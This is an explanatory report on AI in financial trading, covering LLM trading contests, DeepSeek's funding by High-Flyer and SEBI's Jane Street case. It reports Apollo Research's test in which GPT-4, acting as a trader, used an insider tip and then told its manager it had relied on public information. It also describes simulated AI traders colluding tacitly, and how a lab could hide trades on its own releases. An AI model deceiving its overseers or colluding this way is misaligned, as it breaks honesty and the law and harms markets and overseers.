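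Jim Moran, who writes the investment blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 of these public contests. Every one had at least one winner, but the median model made money in only two, so the winner's return alone gives a misleading picture of how the models did. Losses this widespread are harder to explain by bad luck.

Some of the losses came from trading too much. Nof1 said that in its early runs the models took quick, tiny gains that fees erased. In the cryptocurrency contest, Google's Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees on a $10,000 account, while Claude made 38 trades. In the later stock-trading contest, the best performer, Grok 4.20, traded 158 times, while Qwen traded 1,418 times under the same instructions.

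The models were also bad at deciding how much to risk. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 trades on their second platform into six groups by the asset's recent volatility. Median leverage was five times in every group, even though prices in the most volatile group moved 5.7 times as much as in the least volatile. Under the Kelly formula in the section on Medallion, the best leverage is inversely proportional to the square of volatility, so for the same expected return, the agents should have used about one thirtieth as much leverage in the most volatile group as in the least volatile. The exchange's rules forced them out of 0.7% of their positions in the least volatile group and 4.3% in the most volatile.

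Telling the agents to be careful didn't help much. In 45% of cases, they stated how far the price would have to move to wipe out the position, then chose the same bet size anyway. Their leverage depended mostly on a risk setting their users had chosen.

They weren't good at taking profits either. About 43% of positions were up at least 3% at some point within a day, but almost half of these ended in a loss. A simple mechanical rule for when to close positions would have added 0.39% per position on average.

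All of these faults look fixable, since ordinary software can limit the number of trades, reduce the leverage on volatile assets and close positions at set prices. But fixing them might not make the agents profitable. Barton and colleagues calculated that the agents on the second platform would still have lost $148,000 without fees, and concluded that the agents could not predict which way prices would move. The platform's practice accounts also ignored price impact and some of the costs of borrowing, so the results would probably have been worse with real money.

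The comparison with humans is less reliable, because the human traders came from the exchange's leaderboard and may be better than average. The first platform is also an unusually hard test. Its agents traded memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose prices depend almost entirely on fashion, and had to gain 4.6% on each purchase and sale to cover the fees.

A fairer benchmark is a simple portfolio that splits the money equally between all available assets. *MemTrial* (2026) describes two tests against it. In one, language models earned 10.7 to 11.7 basis points a day before costs, about the same as the equal split's 11.4. But they changed their holdings so often that trading costs reduced their returns by 1.0 to 2.5 basis points a day, or roughly 2.5% to 6% a year. In the other test, every portfolio drafted by a language model trailed the equal split by 0.17 to 0.81 percentage points a month, even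 with costs set to zero.

Jia and colleagues report the only clear win against an index in the table. Over five and a half months, their account returned more than twice as much as the fund that tracks the S&P 500, though it had a larger fall in value during that time. But the account ran on fixed rules in place of the language models' judgement. It bought shares that had recently been rising, a well-known strategy that does well in some periods and badly in others. The researchers later estimated that versions with working language models would also have beaten the index. However, keeping a constant share of the money in cash would have done about as well as letting the AI's view of the market decide how much to keep. There is therefore little reason to credit the AI for the portfolio's good performance.

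### Forecasting events and company results

A system might forecast well and still trade poorly, so forecasting is worth testing separately. Prediction markets, where people bet on elections, weather, economic figures and other events, come close to isolating that skill. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to bet on the Kalshi exchange from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and make new decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. They couldn't borrow or put more than 15% of their money into one market. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money, and the models that did more research did no better.

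The same models lost only 1.1% on average on a second exchange, Polymarket. One possible reason is that they could choose from every market there, while on Kalshi they were limited to a fixed list of 29 kinds of market. Another is that the Polymarket test began four weeks later, so the models had only about half as long to lose money.

One version of Grok won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket, but that win rate alone doesn't show that it made money. To profit, a model has to be right more often than the price implies. If it estimates an event's probability at q and pays a price p for the contract, its expected profit is q − p. A trader who pays 75 cents on average and wins 71.4% of the time loses 3.6 cents per contract.

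This is why success in forecasting tournaments doesn't translate directly into trading profits. Language models have improved rapidly at forecasting. Zhang and colleagues cite 2022 research in which they did far worse than human experts, and 2024 research in which groups of models rivalled the accuracy of a human crowd. But a market price already reflects the crowd's forecast, so a model that only matches the crowd earns nothing before fees and loses money after them.

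Some evidence suggests that AI can do part of a financial analyst's job. Intelligent Alpha, a firm that runs an AI-driven fund, gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts, transcripts and a few web searches, and asks them about upcoming earnings. Business Standard reports that ChatGPT got the direction right 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025, the best result so far. Doug Clinton, who runs the firm, says the models tend to improve with each release.

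The 68% would be more informative next to the score of a simple guess. Large American companies beat analysts' earnings forecasts about three quarters of the time, so if the benchmark asks whether a company will do so, always answering "yes" could score higher than ChatGPT. Investors also know about this pattern, and a share can fall after good results if they expected even better ones. Still, the test is closer than the trading contests to how a professional firm would use a language model, because the AI does one narrow task and other software and people build on the result.

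### When several traders have the same forecast

Business Standard reports that JPMorgan, the hedge fund Balyasny and other large firms already use language models for research but keep humans in charge of real trades. A forecast is worth much less if any of these firms could get it from the same model.

The Kyle example from the previous section can show how much less. A share costs $100 and is really worth $102, and each 1,000 shares bought push the price up by one cent. Suppose several traders know the true value and each chooses the most profitable order, given what the others do. With N traders, each buys 200,000 / (N + 1) shares and earns $400,000 / (N + 1)². If the effect of each share on the price stays the same, their profits are:

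| Traders with the forecast | Shares each one buys | Profit for each | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 66,667 | $44,444 | $88,889 |
| 5 | 33,333 | $11,111 | $55,556 |
| 10 | 18,182 | $3,306 | $33,058 |

Ten traders with the same forecast together earn about a third of what one would earn alone, or about 3% each. A laboratory that sold access to its best model would therefore give up most of the model's trading value for forecasts that customers could easily get from it.

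AI traders built on the same model seem to make similar trades. On Barton and colleagues' first platform, where every agent used the same version of Qwen, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same memecoin within a single hour. The agents' holdings also became more alike over the three weeks. This happened even though users had given them different instructions and settings.

The traders in the table would earn more if they all agreed to buy less. With two traders, each could buy 50,000 shares and earn $50,000 instead of $44,444. But either could then cheat by buying 75,000, which would earn the cheater $56,250 and leave the other with $37,500. Companies that fix prices have the same problem, and they usually solve it by talking to each other, which is illegal.

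Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple AI traders can end up cooperating without talking at all. They simulated a market similar to Kyle's, in which several informed traders meet again and again. Each trader used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. After every round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

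new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × value of the best next action)

Here α is how quickly the trader learns and δ is how much weight it gives future profits. The traders couldn't communicate and remembered only one round back. They still learned to trade less aggressively than competitors should, which kept their profits higher. This happened in two ways.

In markets with few noise traders and prices that were slow to reflect an asset's value, the AI traders learned to punish cheating. If the price moved further than it should have, they all went back to trading aggressively for a while, which cost them all money. In the two-trader example, a trader who cheats gains $6,250 once and then loses about $5,556 in every round of punishment, so a patient trader won't cheat.

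This only works if the traders can spot cheating in the price. In the Kyle example, the cheater's extra 25,000 shares move the price by 25 cents, while the noise traders' orders typically move it by a dollar, so the others couldn't reliably tell cheating from noise. Dou and colleagues found, in theory and in their simulations, that punishment fails when there is too much noise trading.

The traders still held back in those noisier markets, but for a reason the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a trader makes a large purchase on good news just as noise traders happen to buy heavily. The price jumps and the trader loses a lot of money. Its estimate of the profit from large purchases drops, so it rarely tries one again and the estimate stays too low. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the large purchase does very well, and the trader repeats it until the estimate comes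 back down to the correct value. Because only the estimates that are too low persist, all the traders become too cautious, which keeps their combined profits high.

The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept, and it uses far simpler algorithms than a leading laboratory would. The second mechanism in particular depends on all the traders being equally naive. A smarter trader would notice that prices were underreacting to news and could earn more than the others by exploiting this. If real AI traders behave like the simulated ones, their cautious trading would leave more profit for an actor with a secret, better system.

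The result also matters for secrecy, because traders that buy less reveal less of what they know through the price, and investigators looking for an illegal agreement wouldn't find one.

### What the tests can show about a hidden system

Beating the market with a public model ought to be hard, even if the model is very good at analysing it, because anyone can rent the model and prices should already reflect its obvious conclusions. The same model might have made money if a single trader had owned it a few years earlier. The contests therefore can't rule out that a laboratory with a large secret lead would do well.

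The tests also put the models at a disadvantage. In the first Alpha Arena contest, the models received only numerical market data, which Nof1's founder Jay Azhang admits language models don't handle very well. Moran expects the same models to do better inside a good hedge fund, with its private research and cheaper trading. Azhang agrees that a model needs a sophisticated system and data around it to have any chance.

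People with a working trading system have good reason to keep quiet about it. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has written that when AI trading strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while." He is probably right, but there would also be silence if nobody had succeeded, so silence can't show whether anyone has.

The tests are evidence against the idea that trading skill comes automatically with general intelligence. Barton and colleagues gave several leading models the same 416 situations from their records and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions. If trading skill improved steadily as models got better, some difference should have appeared, although these were short-term trades and the effect may have been too small to detect. A laboratory would probably have to build the rest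 of a trading firm around its model, as Renaissance did over many years.

It would also have to trust the model with the firm's money and legal obligations. In 2023 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 play a trader at an imaginary company. The company was doing badly and its managers wanted better results. GPT-4 then received a tip about a coming merger and a reminder that trading on such information was forbidden. In many runs it bought the shares anyway and told its manager that it had relied on public information.

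GPT-4 is an old model, and Apollo designed the situation to pressure it, so the demonstration doesn't show how often a current system would do the same. But a laboratory that let an AI choose trades could break insider trading law without knowing it, and its records would contain a false explanation for the trade.

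## High-Flyer: trading profits that paid for DeepSeek

DeepMind hoped that trading would pay for AI research. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer is the clearest real case of trading income paying for a leading AI laboratory. Its main owner, Liang Wenfeng, used the fund's money and computers to start DeepSeek, whose models rivalled the best American ones by early 2025.

High-Flyer made money with machine learning of a kind that other funds also used, and Liang then spent some of it building much more capable AI. Because the money came first, the case doesn't quite match Mollick's scenario. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek's language models have improved High-Flyer's trading.

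### How the fund grew

Liang and two university classmates began trading Chinese shares in 2008, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund*. They tried several approaches before settling on computer models in 2015, the year they set up High-Flyer. Their first model used only prices and trading volumes. In 2016 they tried machine learning, which can find patterns that a simple model with one fixed weight for each input would miss. For example, heavy trading might predict a rise in a calm market and a fall in a nervous one.

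High-Flyer built machine learning into its products in 2018. In a 2020 brochure, the company claimed that its flagship product had beaten the CSI 500, an index of medium-sized Chinese companies, by a combined 120 percentage points in three years. The firm managed more than 10 billion yuan in 2019, according to the Chinese-language article *創收近49億人民幣！梁文鋒旗下幻方量化2025收益率56.6% 奪百億級量化基金業績榜第二* (陳, 2026). By 2021 it managed more than 90 billion yuan, and its assets peaked at over $12 billion.

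In late 2021, some of High-Flyer's funds had their worst falls ever. That December the firm told investors that its AI had mistimed trades and performed badly during large market swings. "We feel deeply guilty," it wrote. It stopped accepting new money and said it would shrink. Three months later its head of marketing advised clients who couldn't stand volatility to withdraw their money. Assets eventually fell by more than a third.

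High-Flyer may have grown too big for its strategies. Its assets had increased about ninefold in two years, and Renaissance had kept Medallion small to avoid this problem. But size was probably only part of the explanation, since High-Flyer blamed the timing of its trades and 2021 was a turbulent year for Chinese shares.

By then High-Flyer had already made its most important purchase for DeepSeek, the Nvidia GPUs that companies use to train AI models. It had 10,000 of them in 2021. The United States later banned exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, so Chinese companies could no longer buy them legally at any price. A fund that trades with machine learning has an ordinary reason to own such chips, so even a secretive owner could have bought them without much explanation.

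Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer's AI research unit. He has said that High-Flyer's research budget paid for DeepSeek's work, and DeepSeek also used the fund's computers. None of this was secret, so rivals knew who owned the fund and what he was spending the money on, though not the details of how the fund traded.

### What the clients earned and what the owner earned

High-Flyer's funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025, and the firm managed more than 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion). Only one other Chinese computer-driven fund with more than 10 billion yuan did better. The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) takes the return from PaiPaiWang, a consultancy that tracks Chinese funds. PaiPaiWang can count only products whose managers share their data, so the average may leave out some weaker ones.

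Part of the 56.6% return came from the market. In 2024 High-Flyer gave up its market-neutral products, which balanced purchases against short positions, and it now runs "long-only" funds, which hold shares and try to beat an index. Similar Chinese funds made 35% on average in 2025, so High-Flyer beat them by about 22 percentage points, which is still a lot for a year.

A longer record gives stronger evidence of an edge. By July 2026, one High-Flyer product had beaten its index by 24 percentage points a year for almost eight years, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder’s fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants* (2026). Luck probably doesn't explain a margin that large over that long, although this is one product out of several. Across the firm, the average return was 114% over the five years to 2025 by 陳's figures, or about 16.5% a year, which is far below Medallion's returns.

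Most of these gains belonged to High-Flyer's clients, and Liang's firm received fees. Li Minghong, investment director at the Shanghai firm E Tiger Private Fund Partners, estimated that High-Flyer could have taken in more than $700 million (about 4.9 billion yuan) in 2025. He assumed that it charged 1% of the money it managed and 20% of the profits.

Li's assumptions leave open how much money the funds had at the start of the year, and the answer depends heavily on it:

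| Money at the start of 2025 | Clients' gain at 56.6% | Fees at 1% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 45 billion yuan, growing to 70 billion | 25 billion yuan | about 5.8 billion yuan |
| 60 billion yuan | 34 billion yuan | about 7.5 billion yuan |
| 70 billion yuan | 40 billion yuan | about 8.6 billion yuan |

The last row matches a claim in 世界新聞網's *梁文鋒身價360億美元 躍全球AI首富 超越OpenAI創始人*, a Chinese-language profile of Liang, that High-Flyer earned its clients nearly 39.6 billion yuan. That sum is 70 billion yuan multiplied by the year's 56.6% return, and it is too high if the funds held 70 billion after the gains. Bloomberg had put assets at around 60 billion yuan in January 2025. The year's return would have raised that to 94 billion, so either clients withdrew a lot during the year or these totals are very approximate.

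Li's figure is below all three rows. It could be right if High-Flyer charged no performance fee on some of the money, for instance because it belonged to the firm or its staff. He was estimating revenue, from which the firm still had to cover wages, computers and tax. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, repeats a rumour that High-Flyer makes a profit of about 5 billion yuan a year. This is so close to Li's revenue estimate that somebody may have confused revenue with profit.

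Liang also shares the income with the other owners. Bloomberg assumed in 2025 that he held 51% of High-Flyer, while 陳 puts his stake at 85%. Those stakes would give him between 2.5 and 4.2 billion yuan of the fees Li estimates, before costs.

Outsiders had badly underestimated this business. In January 2025, the Bloomberg Billionaires Index valued Liang's assumed 51% stake at $71 million, which made the whole firm worth about $140 million. If Li is right, the firm took in five times that amount within the year. A private fund manager can evidently earn several hundred million dollars a year with the public largely unaware of it, even when its name and returns are known.

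### Two rounds of outside money

DeepSeek took no outside investment for its first three years. Liang said it lacked advanced chips, not money. In June 2026 it closed its first funding round at around 50 billion yuan, including about 20 billion of Liang's own money, according to an unnamed source cited in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The round valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan, including the new money.

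聯合新聞網's *首輪融資 DeepSeek傳獲2200億投資*, a Taiwanese report based on the technology outlet The Information, describes the terms of DeepSeek's first funding round. The internet company Tencent put in 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. Most investors received a share of any profits but no votes, and they couldn't sell for five years. They had to pay into partnerships that Liang managed instead of buying DeepSeek shares directly. The exception was a state AI fund, which invested about 1 billion yuan, got votes and could sell at any time.

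No public accounts show where Liang got 20 billion yuan. 世界新聞網 attributes the money to High-Flyer's fees, but on Li's estimate that sum equals about four years of the whole firm's revenue at the 2025 rate, and 2025 was an exceptionally good year. Liang's own share of the fees would have taken five to eight years to reach it. He had been collecting fees since the fund's boom, and he may also have had a lot of his own money in the funds, where it would have earned the full return. He could also have borrowed some of the 20 billion.

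Reports in October 2026 of an 80 billion yuan fundraising refer to DeepSeek's second round. DeepSeek launched it in July, after the first had closed, at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan before the new money (The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*). It first sought 50 billion yuan, and by October 6 it was close to securing at least 80 billion (Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding*, 2026). The target then rose again to 100 billion. At that target, the two rounds total about 150 billion yuan, which already includes the 80 billion.

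The second round had closed at 100 billion yuan by October 24, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Financing Reaches 100 Billion Yuan After Fundraising Goal Rises* (2026). The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) reports that the round valued DeepSeek at about $86 billion. Liang's stake fell from 81.65% in June to 67.4%. If he had invested nothing, selling 100 billion yuan of new shares in a company worth 500 billion would have reduced his stake to 68%, so he probably contributed little or nothing this time. DeepSeek is preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2027.

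### Why the fund was no longer enough

The second round alone raised about twenty times what Li estimates High-Flyer took in during 2025, so a better trading year wouldn't have closed the gap.

DeepSeek's costs had also risen. Its V3 model reportedly cost less than $6 million to train, although that figure covers only the final training run and some rivals doubt it. 虎嗅网 puts a single training run for its successor, V4, at more than $500 million, partly because DeepSeek was moving from Nvidia's chips and software to Huawei's. The article gives no source for this figure. If it is roughly right, one run would use up most of a very good year's fees. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) names computing power as the main purpose of the second round and says DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia.

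DeepSeek also had to keep its staff, and cash could only partly solve that problem. Large Chinese companies had been offering its leading researchers packages worth tens of millions of yuan or more. A laboratory can respond by giving employees shares, but employees can't easily tell what the shares are worth until an outside investment round sets a price. A secret laboratory would have trouble raising outside investment because it would have to tell investors what they were buying.

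High-Flyer's income is also unreliable. All nine products that PaiPaiWang listed for the firm fell by more than 20% in July 2026, and eight of them were then down for the year, according to the journalist 李 (2026) in *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%*. One product lost 19.59% in October and was down 18.61% for the year, according to 杨 (2026) in *科技股急跌重挫私募*.

These losses are weak evidence about the quality of High-Flyer's models, because most of its competitors had similar losses. Chinese funds that track the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies, lost 16.7% on average in October (联合早报's *中国量化基金在10月科技股抛售潮中转亏*). But the losses could greatly reduce its owner's income, because hedge funds normally earn performance fees only on new gains. A client who is down 18.61% has to make at least 23% before paying any. If High-Flyer collected only the 1% management fee on 70 billion yuan, it would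 receive 700 million yuan, or about $100 million, a seventh of Li's estimate for 2025.

An AI laboratory can't easily cut its spending by six sevenths for a year. High-Flyer's funds can't bet on falling prices, so they tend to lose money when technology shares fall, which is also when outside investors are most likely to become cautious about AI. DeepSeek was lucky that investors were still eager to buy its shares in the autumn of 2026. A market-neutral fund like Medallion would be a steadier source of money, but High-Flyer had closed its market-neutral products.

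High-Flyer's profits let Liang run DeepSeek for about three years without answering to outside investors, and by then he could set terms that most founders would never get. The fund also made him far richer through DeepSeek than through trading. The Bloomberg index put his fortune at $55 billion in November 2026, nearly all of it the estimated value of his DeepSeek stake, which he can't easily turn into cash. High-Flyer would need almost eighty years at $700 million a year to take in that much. In this case the market has valued DeepSeek, which publishes its models, far above High-Flyer, although Mollick thinks that trading beats selling access to an AI.

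### The suspicion about Nvidia

DeepSeek released R1, a model designed to reason through problems step by step, on January 20, 2025. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors worried that good AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought. No company on Wall Street had ever lost so much market value in one day.

Bill Ackman, who runs the American hedge fund Pershing Square, asked on social media how likely it was that DeepSeek's hedge fund affiliate, High-Flyer, had made a fortune from short-dated put options on Nvidia and other companies. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date, so it gains value when the share falls. Ackman gave no evidence that High-Flyer had made such a trade. Figures for the supposed profit circulated online without trading records or a named source. No such records have become public since, and no regulator appears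 to have announced an inquiry.

Short sellers together made $6.6 billion on Nvidia that day, according to an estimate by the data company Ortex in wallstreet-online's *Nvidia, Broadcom, SMCI & Co*. To make $1 billion this way, High-Flyer would have needed a short position of about $5.9 billion, or 15% of all Nvidia shares sold short. It managed only about $8 billion at the time, presumably nearly all in Chinese shares.

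Options could have produced the same profit for much less money. Suppose a share costs $100. A put option that gives its owner the right to sell the share at $95 within the next week might cost 50 cents. If the share falls to $83, the option is worth $12, or 24 times what the buyer paid. High-Flyer's long-only policy makes such a bet unlikely in its clients' funds, but it doesn't rule out a bet with the owners' own money. The suspicion could therefore be true, but it is unsupported.

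The delay between the release and the crash makes that trade less plausible, at least with the short-dated options Ackman had in mind. Someone who knew the release date and bought options expiring that Friday, January 24, would have missed the crash by one trading day. Much of the alarming news was also older than R1. The training cost of less than $6 million was for V3, which DeepSeek had released in December 2024. Anyone could have read about it and bet against Nvidia weeks before the price fell, but hardly anyone did, and only about 1.2% of Nvidia's shares were sold short.

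### How a developer could trade on its own release

A laboratory that bets on the effects of its own AI, as in the first section, also knows the release date and can choose it. It can build a position before the release and close it once prices have reacted.

Say a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that its release will make a chipmaker's shares fall by 15% within a month, and expects no change on average otherwise. A short position then has an expected gain of 0.2 × 15% = 3%, a very large edge by the standards of the section on price impact. Suppose $30 billion of the shares change hands each day and their daily volatility is 3%. If the laboratory sells 1% of the volume every day for ten days, it ends up with a short position of $3 billion, or 10% of one day's volume. With Y set at 1, the square-root law gives an average cost of

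⅔ × 3% × √0.1 ≈ 0.63%

The expected profit is $3 billion × (3% − 0.63%), or about $71 million, before the cost of closing the position. If the shares fall by 15%, the laboratory makes about $430 million.

The expected profit is large for a month's work but small relative to the risk. With a daily standard deviation of 3%, ordinary price movements over 21 trading days have a standard deviation of 3% × √21, or almost 14%. On a $3 billion position this is about $410 million, nearly six times the expected profit. The laboratory can't spread this risk over thousands of similar bets, because it releases only a few important models a year. Nvidia's short sellers made a record one-day profit in the crash, but they had lost about $24 billion over the previous few years, and the shares regained almost 9% the next day.

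Such a bet is also much easier to notice than trading like Medallion's. When a fund buys and sells thousands of shares every day, an investigator has no obvious place to start. After a crash like Nvidia's, the investigator starts with a share, a date and a short list of people who knew about the release. Brokers' records then show who sold beforehand and whether they normally traded that share. Short-dated options stand out even more, because relatively few people buy any particular one and a large purchase makes money only if the price moves soon.

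The laboratory could make the pattern less obvious by starting months earlier, but it would then be exposed to ordinary movements in the share prices for longer. It could bet against less obvious companies, such as electricity suppliers, whose shares also fell on January 27, but these markets are smaller. Short sellers of Super Micro, Equinix, Vistra and other AI-related companies made just over $900 million in total that day. It could also trade through a fund with no visible link to itself, which would help until a broker or regulator asked who owned the fund. Ackman became suspicious because DeepSeek and a hedge fund had the same owner, without knowing of any unusual trade.

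Some traders openly bet on the effect of their own announcements. In May 2026 Culper Research, a small New York firm, published a 40-page report alleging that Nvidia's chips were still reaching China, and disclosed that it had bet against the shares (CBS News' *Nvidia short-seller warned in May of CEO Jensen Huang's ties*). When related news came out months later, Nvidia's value fell by $450 billion in two days. Culper would have profited from that fall only if it had kept its position open. An AI laboratory could likewise disclose its bet on the day of a release, if the trade was lawful. The laboratory might then find it harder to buy chips from the company it had bet against.

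## Jane Street in India: how a profitable strategy came to light

An Indian regulator has examined Jane Street's trades minute by minute, whereas nobody has produced records of a High-Flyer bet against Nvidia. Jane Street is a New York market maker that trades its own money in 45 countries. It made 365 billion rupees, or $4.3 billion, in India between January 2023 and March 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The public first learned how profitable India was for the firm because it sued two of its former traders.

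### The lawsuit in New York

Doug Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood left Jane Street for the hedge fund Millennium in early 2024, and later said this was largely because they were disappointed with their pay (BNN Bloomberg (2024)). On April 12 Jane Street sued them and Millennium, accusing them of stealing an "immensely valuable" strategy, and blacked out the details in its complaint. A week later, someone at a court hearing let slip that the strategy involved options in India and had earned Jane Street $1 billion in a year.

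Jane Street and Millennium disagreed about whether there was any secret to steal. Jane Street said its profits from the strategy had halved in March, and it thought only a competitor using the same strategy could explain the drop. Millennium answered that its new traders were using basic methods found in textbooks (BQ Prime's *Jane Street's Trade Boosts Foreign Interest in Lucrative Indian Options Market*).

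Jane Street estimated that it lost more than $150 million in profits in February and March. In BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024), Schadewald calls this "not only wrong, but impossible", because he and Spottiswood had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April. A new competitor can cost a firm more than the competitor earns, but usually not 37 times as much. In the two-trader version of Kyle's model, the first trader's profit falls by $55,556 when a second trader arrives and earns $44,444.

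In May the judge ordered Jane Street to describe the strategy to him, but the public never saw the description. By October, Millennium's lawyers had a better argument, which was that Jane Street's India options team had posted record results in the months after the two traders left (Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024)). The parties settled in December without disclosing the terms.

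### From the newspapers to the regulator

By then the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, was already looking at Jane Street. SEBI later wrote that it had begun its inquiry in response to two press articles from April 2024, one about the courtroom disclosure and the other about Schadewald's reply. This account is in the background section of its order, available as the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

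In July 2024 SEBI asked the National Stock Exchange (NSE) to examine Jane Street's trades. The exchange reported in November, and SEBI's own surveillance department finished a review in December. Both reportedly found no evidence that Jane Street had moved share indexes to benefit its options, and both advised against going further (Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*).

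SEBI nevertheless set up a new team that month. It says it had noticed unusual volatility on days when options expired, and a few traders taking by far the largest risks. Jane Street suspects that a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates prompted the move. Its lawyers say the fund complained about the firm and met a senior SEBI official in person, according to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*.

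In February 2025 the NSE warned Jane Street to stop taking very large positions and trading in ways that might influence an index. On July 3 SEBI barred four Jane Street companies from the market and ordered them to hand over 4,843.57 crore rupees (The Week's *Sebi bans Jane Street entities for alleged expiry-day index manipulation* (2025)). That is about $570 million at Fortune's exchange rate.

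SEBI calculated that Jane Street made a total profit of 36,502 crore rupees over the 27 months. The firm made 43,289 crore on index options and about 900 crore on options on individual shares, and lost 7,687 crore on shares and futures.

SEBI impounded Jane Street's options profit from 21 days: 4,474 crore from 18 days in the main period and 370 crore from three days in May 2025. It didn't deduct the 201 crore that Jane Street lost on shares and futures during the 18 days. The impounded sum is about an eighth of Jane Street's total profit in India, so SEBI didn't accuse the firm in the order of making most of that profit illegally.

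### One day in SEBI's figures

Most of the allegations concern options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. A call option gains value when the index rises, and a put gains value when it falls. On the day an option expires, a small move in the index can multiply the option's value.

SEBI looked most closely at January 17, 2024, Jane Street's most profitable day in these options. Trading in Bank Nifty options that day was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the index's 12 shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares. SEBI argues that a rich trader could therefore move the index by trading in the small share market and profit in the much larger options market.

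The index opened 3.2% lower that morning, at 46,574, apparently because HDFC Bank's results had disappointed investors. SEBI says Jane Street then did the following:

1. Between 9:15 and 11:47, it bought 4,370 crore ($515 million) of bank shares and futures on them. Its purchases made up 15% to 25% of the trading in nearly every one of these shares and supported the index.
2. During the same hours it bought puts and sold calls. Together they were a bet against the index equivalent to selling 32,115 crore ($3.8 billion) of shares, or 7.3 times what it had bought.
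3. From 11:49 until the market closed, it sold 5,372 crore ($633 million) of shares and futures, which pushed the index down.
4. The index closed at 46,064. Jane Street lost 61.6 crore ($7 million) on the shares and futures and made 735 crore ($87 million) on the options.

The profit arose from changes in option prices. For example, one put that paid out if the index finished below 47,000 rose from 122 rupees at 9:22 to 936 rupees just before the close.

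SEBI found the same pattern on 14 other days. On the remaining six, it alleges that Jane Street traded heavily in the last hour or two to push the index's closing level in the direction that favored its options positions.

### Was it arbitrage?

Jane Street says it was doing ordinary index arbitrage. Buying a call and selling a put at the same strike price (the index level written into the contract) has the same result as buying the index at that price. Option prices therefore imply a level for the index:

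implied level = strike price + price of the call − price of the put

If the implied level is above the actual index, a trader can sell the index through options, buy the shares, and keep the difference when the options expire. Buying the shares pushes the index towards the implied level, but this corrects a mispricing.

Prices in the National Stock Exchange of India copy of the order support part of this defence. For options with a strike price of 47,000, the formula gives:

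| End of the minute starting at | Bank Nifty | Level implied by options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:16 | 46,879 | 47,180 | 300 |
| 9:17 | 47,015 | 47,109 | 95 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

Options were much too expensive relative to the shares in the first minute, so options traders were already valuing the index well above its actual level. The gap almost closed within eight minutes. These prices are hard to reconcile with SEBI's argument that Jane Street's share purchases misled people into paying too much for calls.

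The trade sizes fit the defence badly, though. In an arbitrage, the trader buys about as much in shares as they sell through options. In those eight minutes, Jane Street bought ₹572 crore of the six largest bank shares and their futures, and sold the equivalent of ₹8,751 crore through options, about 15 times as much. The excess options position was a bet that the index would fall.

In August 2024 Jane Street told SEBI that the share trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta" (exposure to movements in the index). This could explain the morning purchases, which offset part of the bet against the index. But Jane Street began selling the shares at 11:49, when its options bet against the index was still growing. That bet peaked at about 13:53, so the early sales added to its exposure.

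SEBI's measure of how far Jane Street moved prices is less convincing. SEBI compared the price of each Jane Street trade with the price of the trade before it and added up the differences. For ICICI Bank, the total in one morning was +1,653 rupees, although the share cost about 990 rupees and ended the period 6 rupees lower. The total for everyone else's trades was −1,659 rupees.

These totals are so large because the price bounces between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. Suppose trades alternate between Jane Street buying at 990.25 and somebody else selling at 990.00. Each purchase adds a quarter of a rupee to Jane Street's total, so 6,600 purchases add 1,650 rupees even if the price hasn't changed overall. The measure is relevant because it shows that Jane Street was in a hurry to buy, but it doesn't show how much the purchases raised the index.

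The square-root law from the section on price impact gives a rough alternative estimate. Jane Street's purchases that morning were about 6% of the day's trading in the bank shares and their futures. With a daily volatility of 2% and Y at 1, they would have raised prices by about 0.5%, or 230 points on the index. The index fell by more than 1,100 points between 9:22 and the close. The estimate may be too low because the law describes single shares, and Jane Street was buying shares in 11 banks at once.

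Even so, a 0.5% distortion would have been worth up to 160 crore on an options bet of 32,115 crore, well above the 61.6 crore lost on shares and futures. Manipulation could therefore have earned more than it cost while accounting for only about a fifth of the day's profit. Most of the rest probably came from betting on a fall that would have happened anyway.

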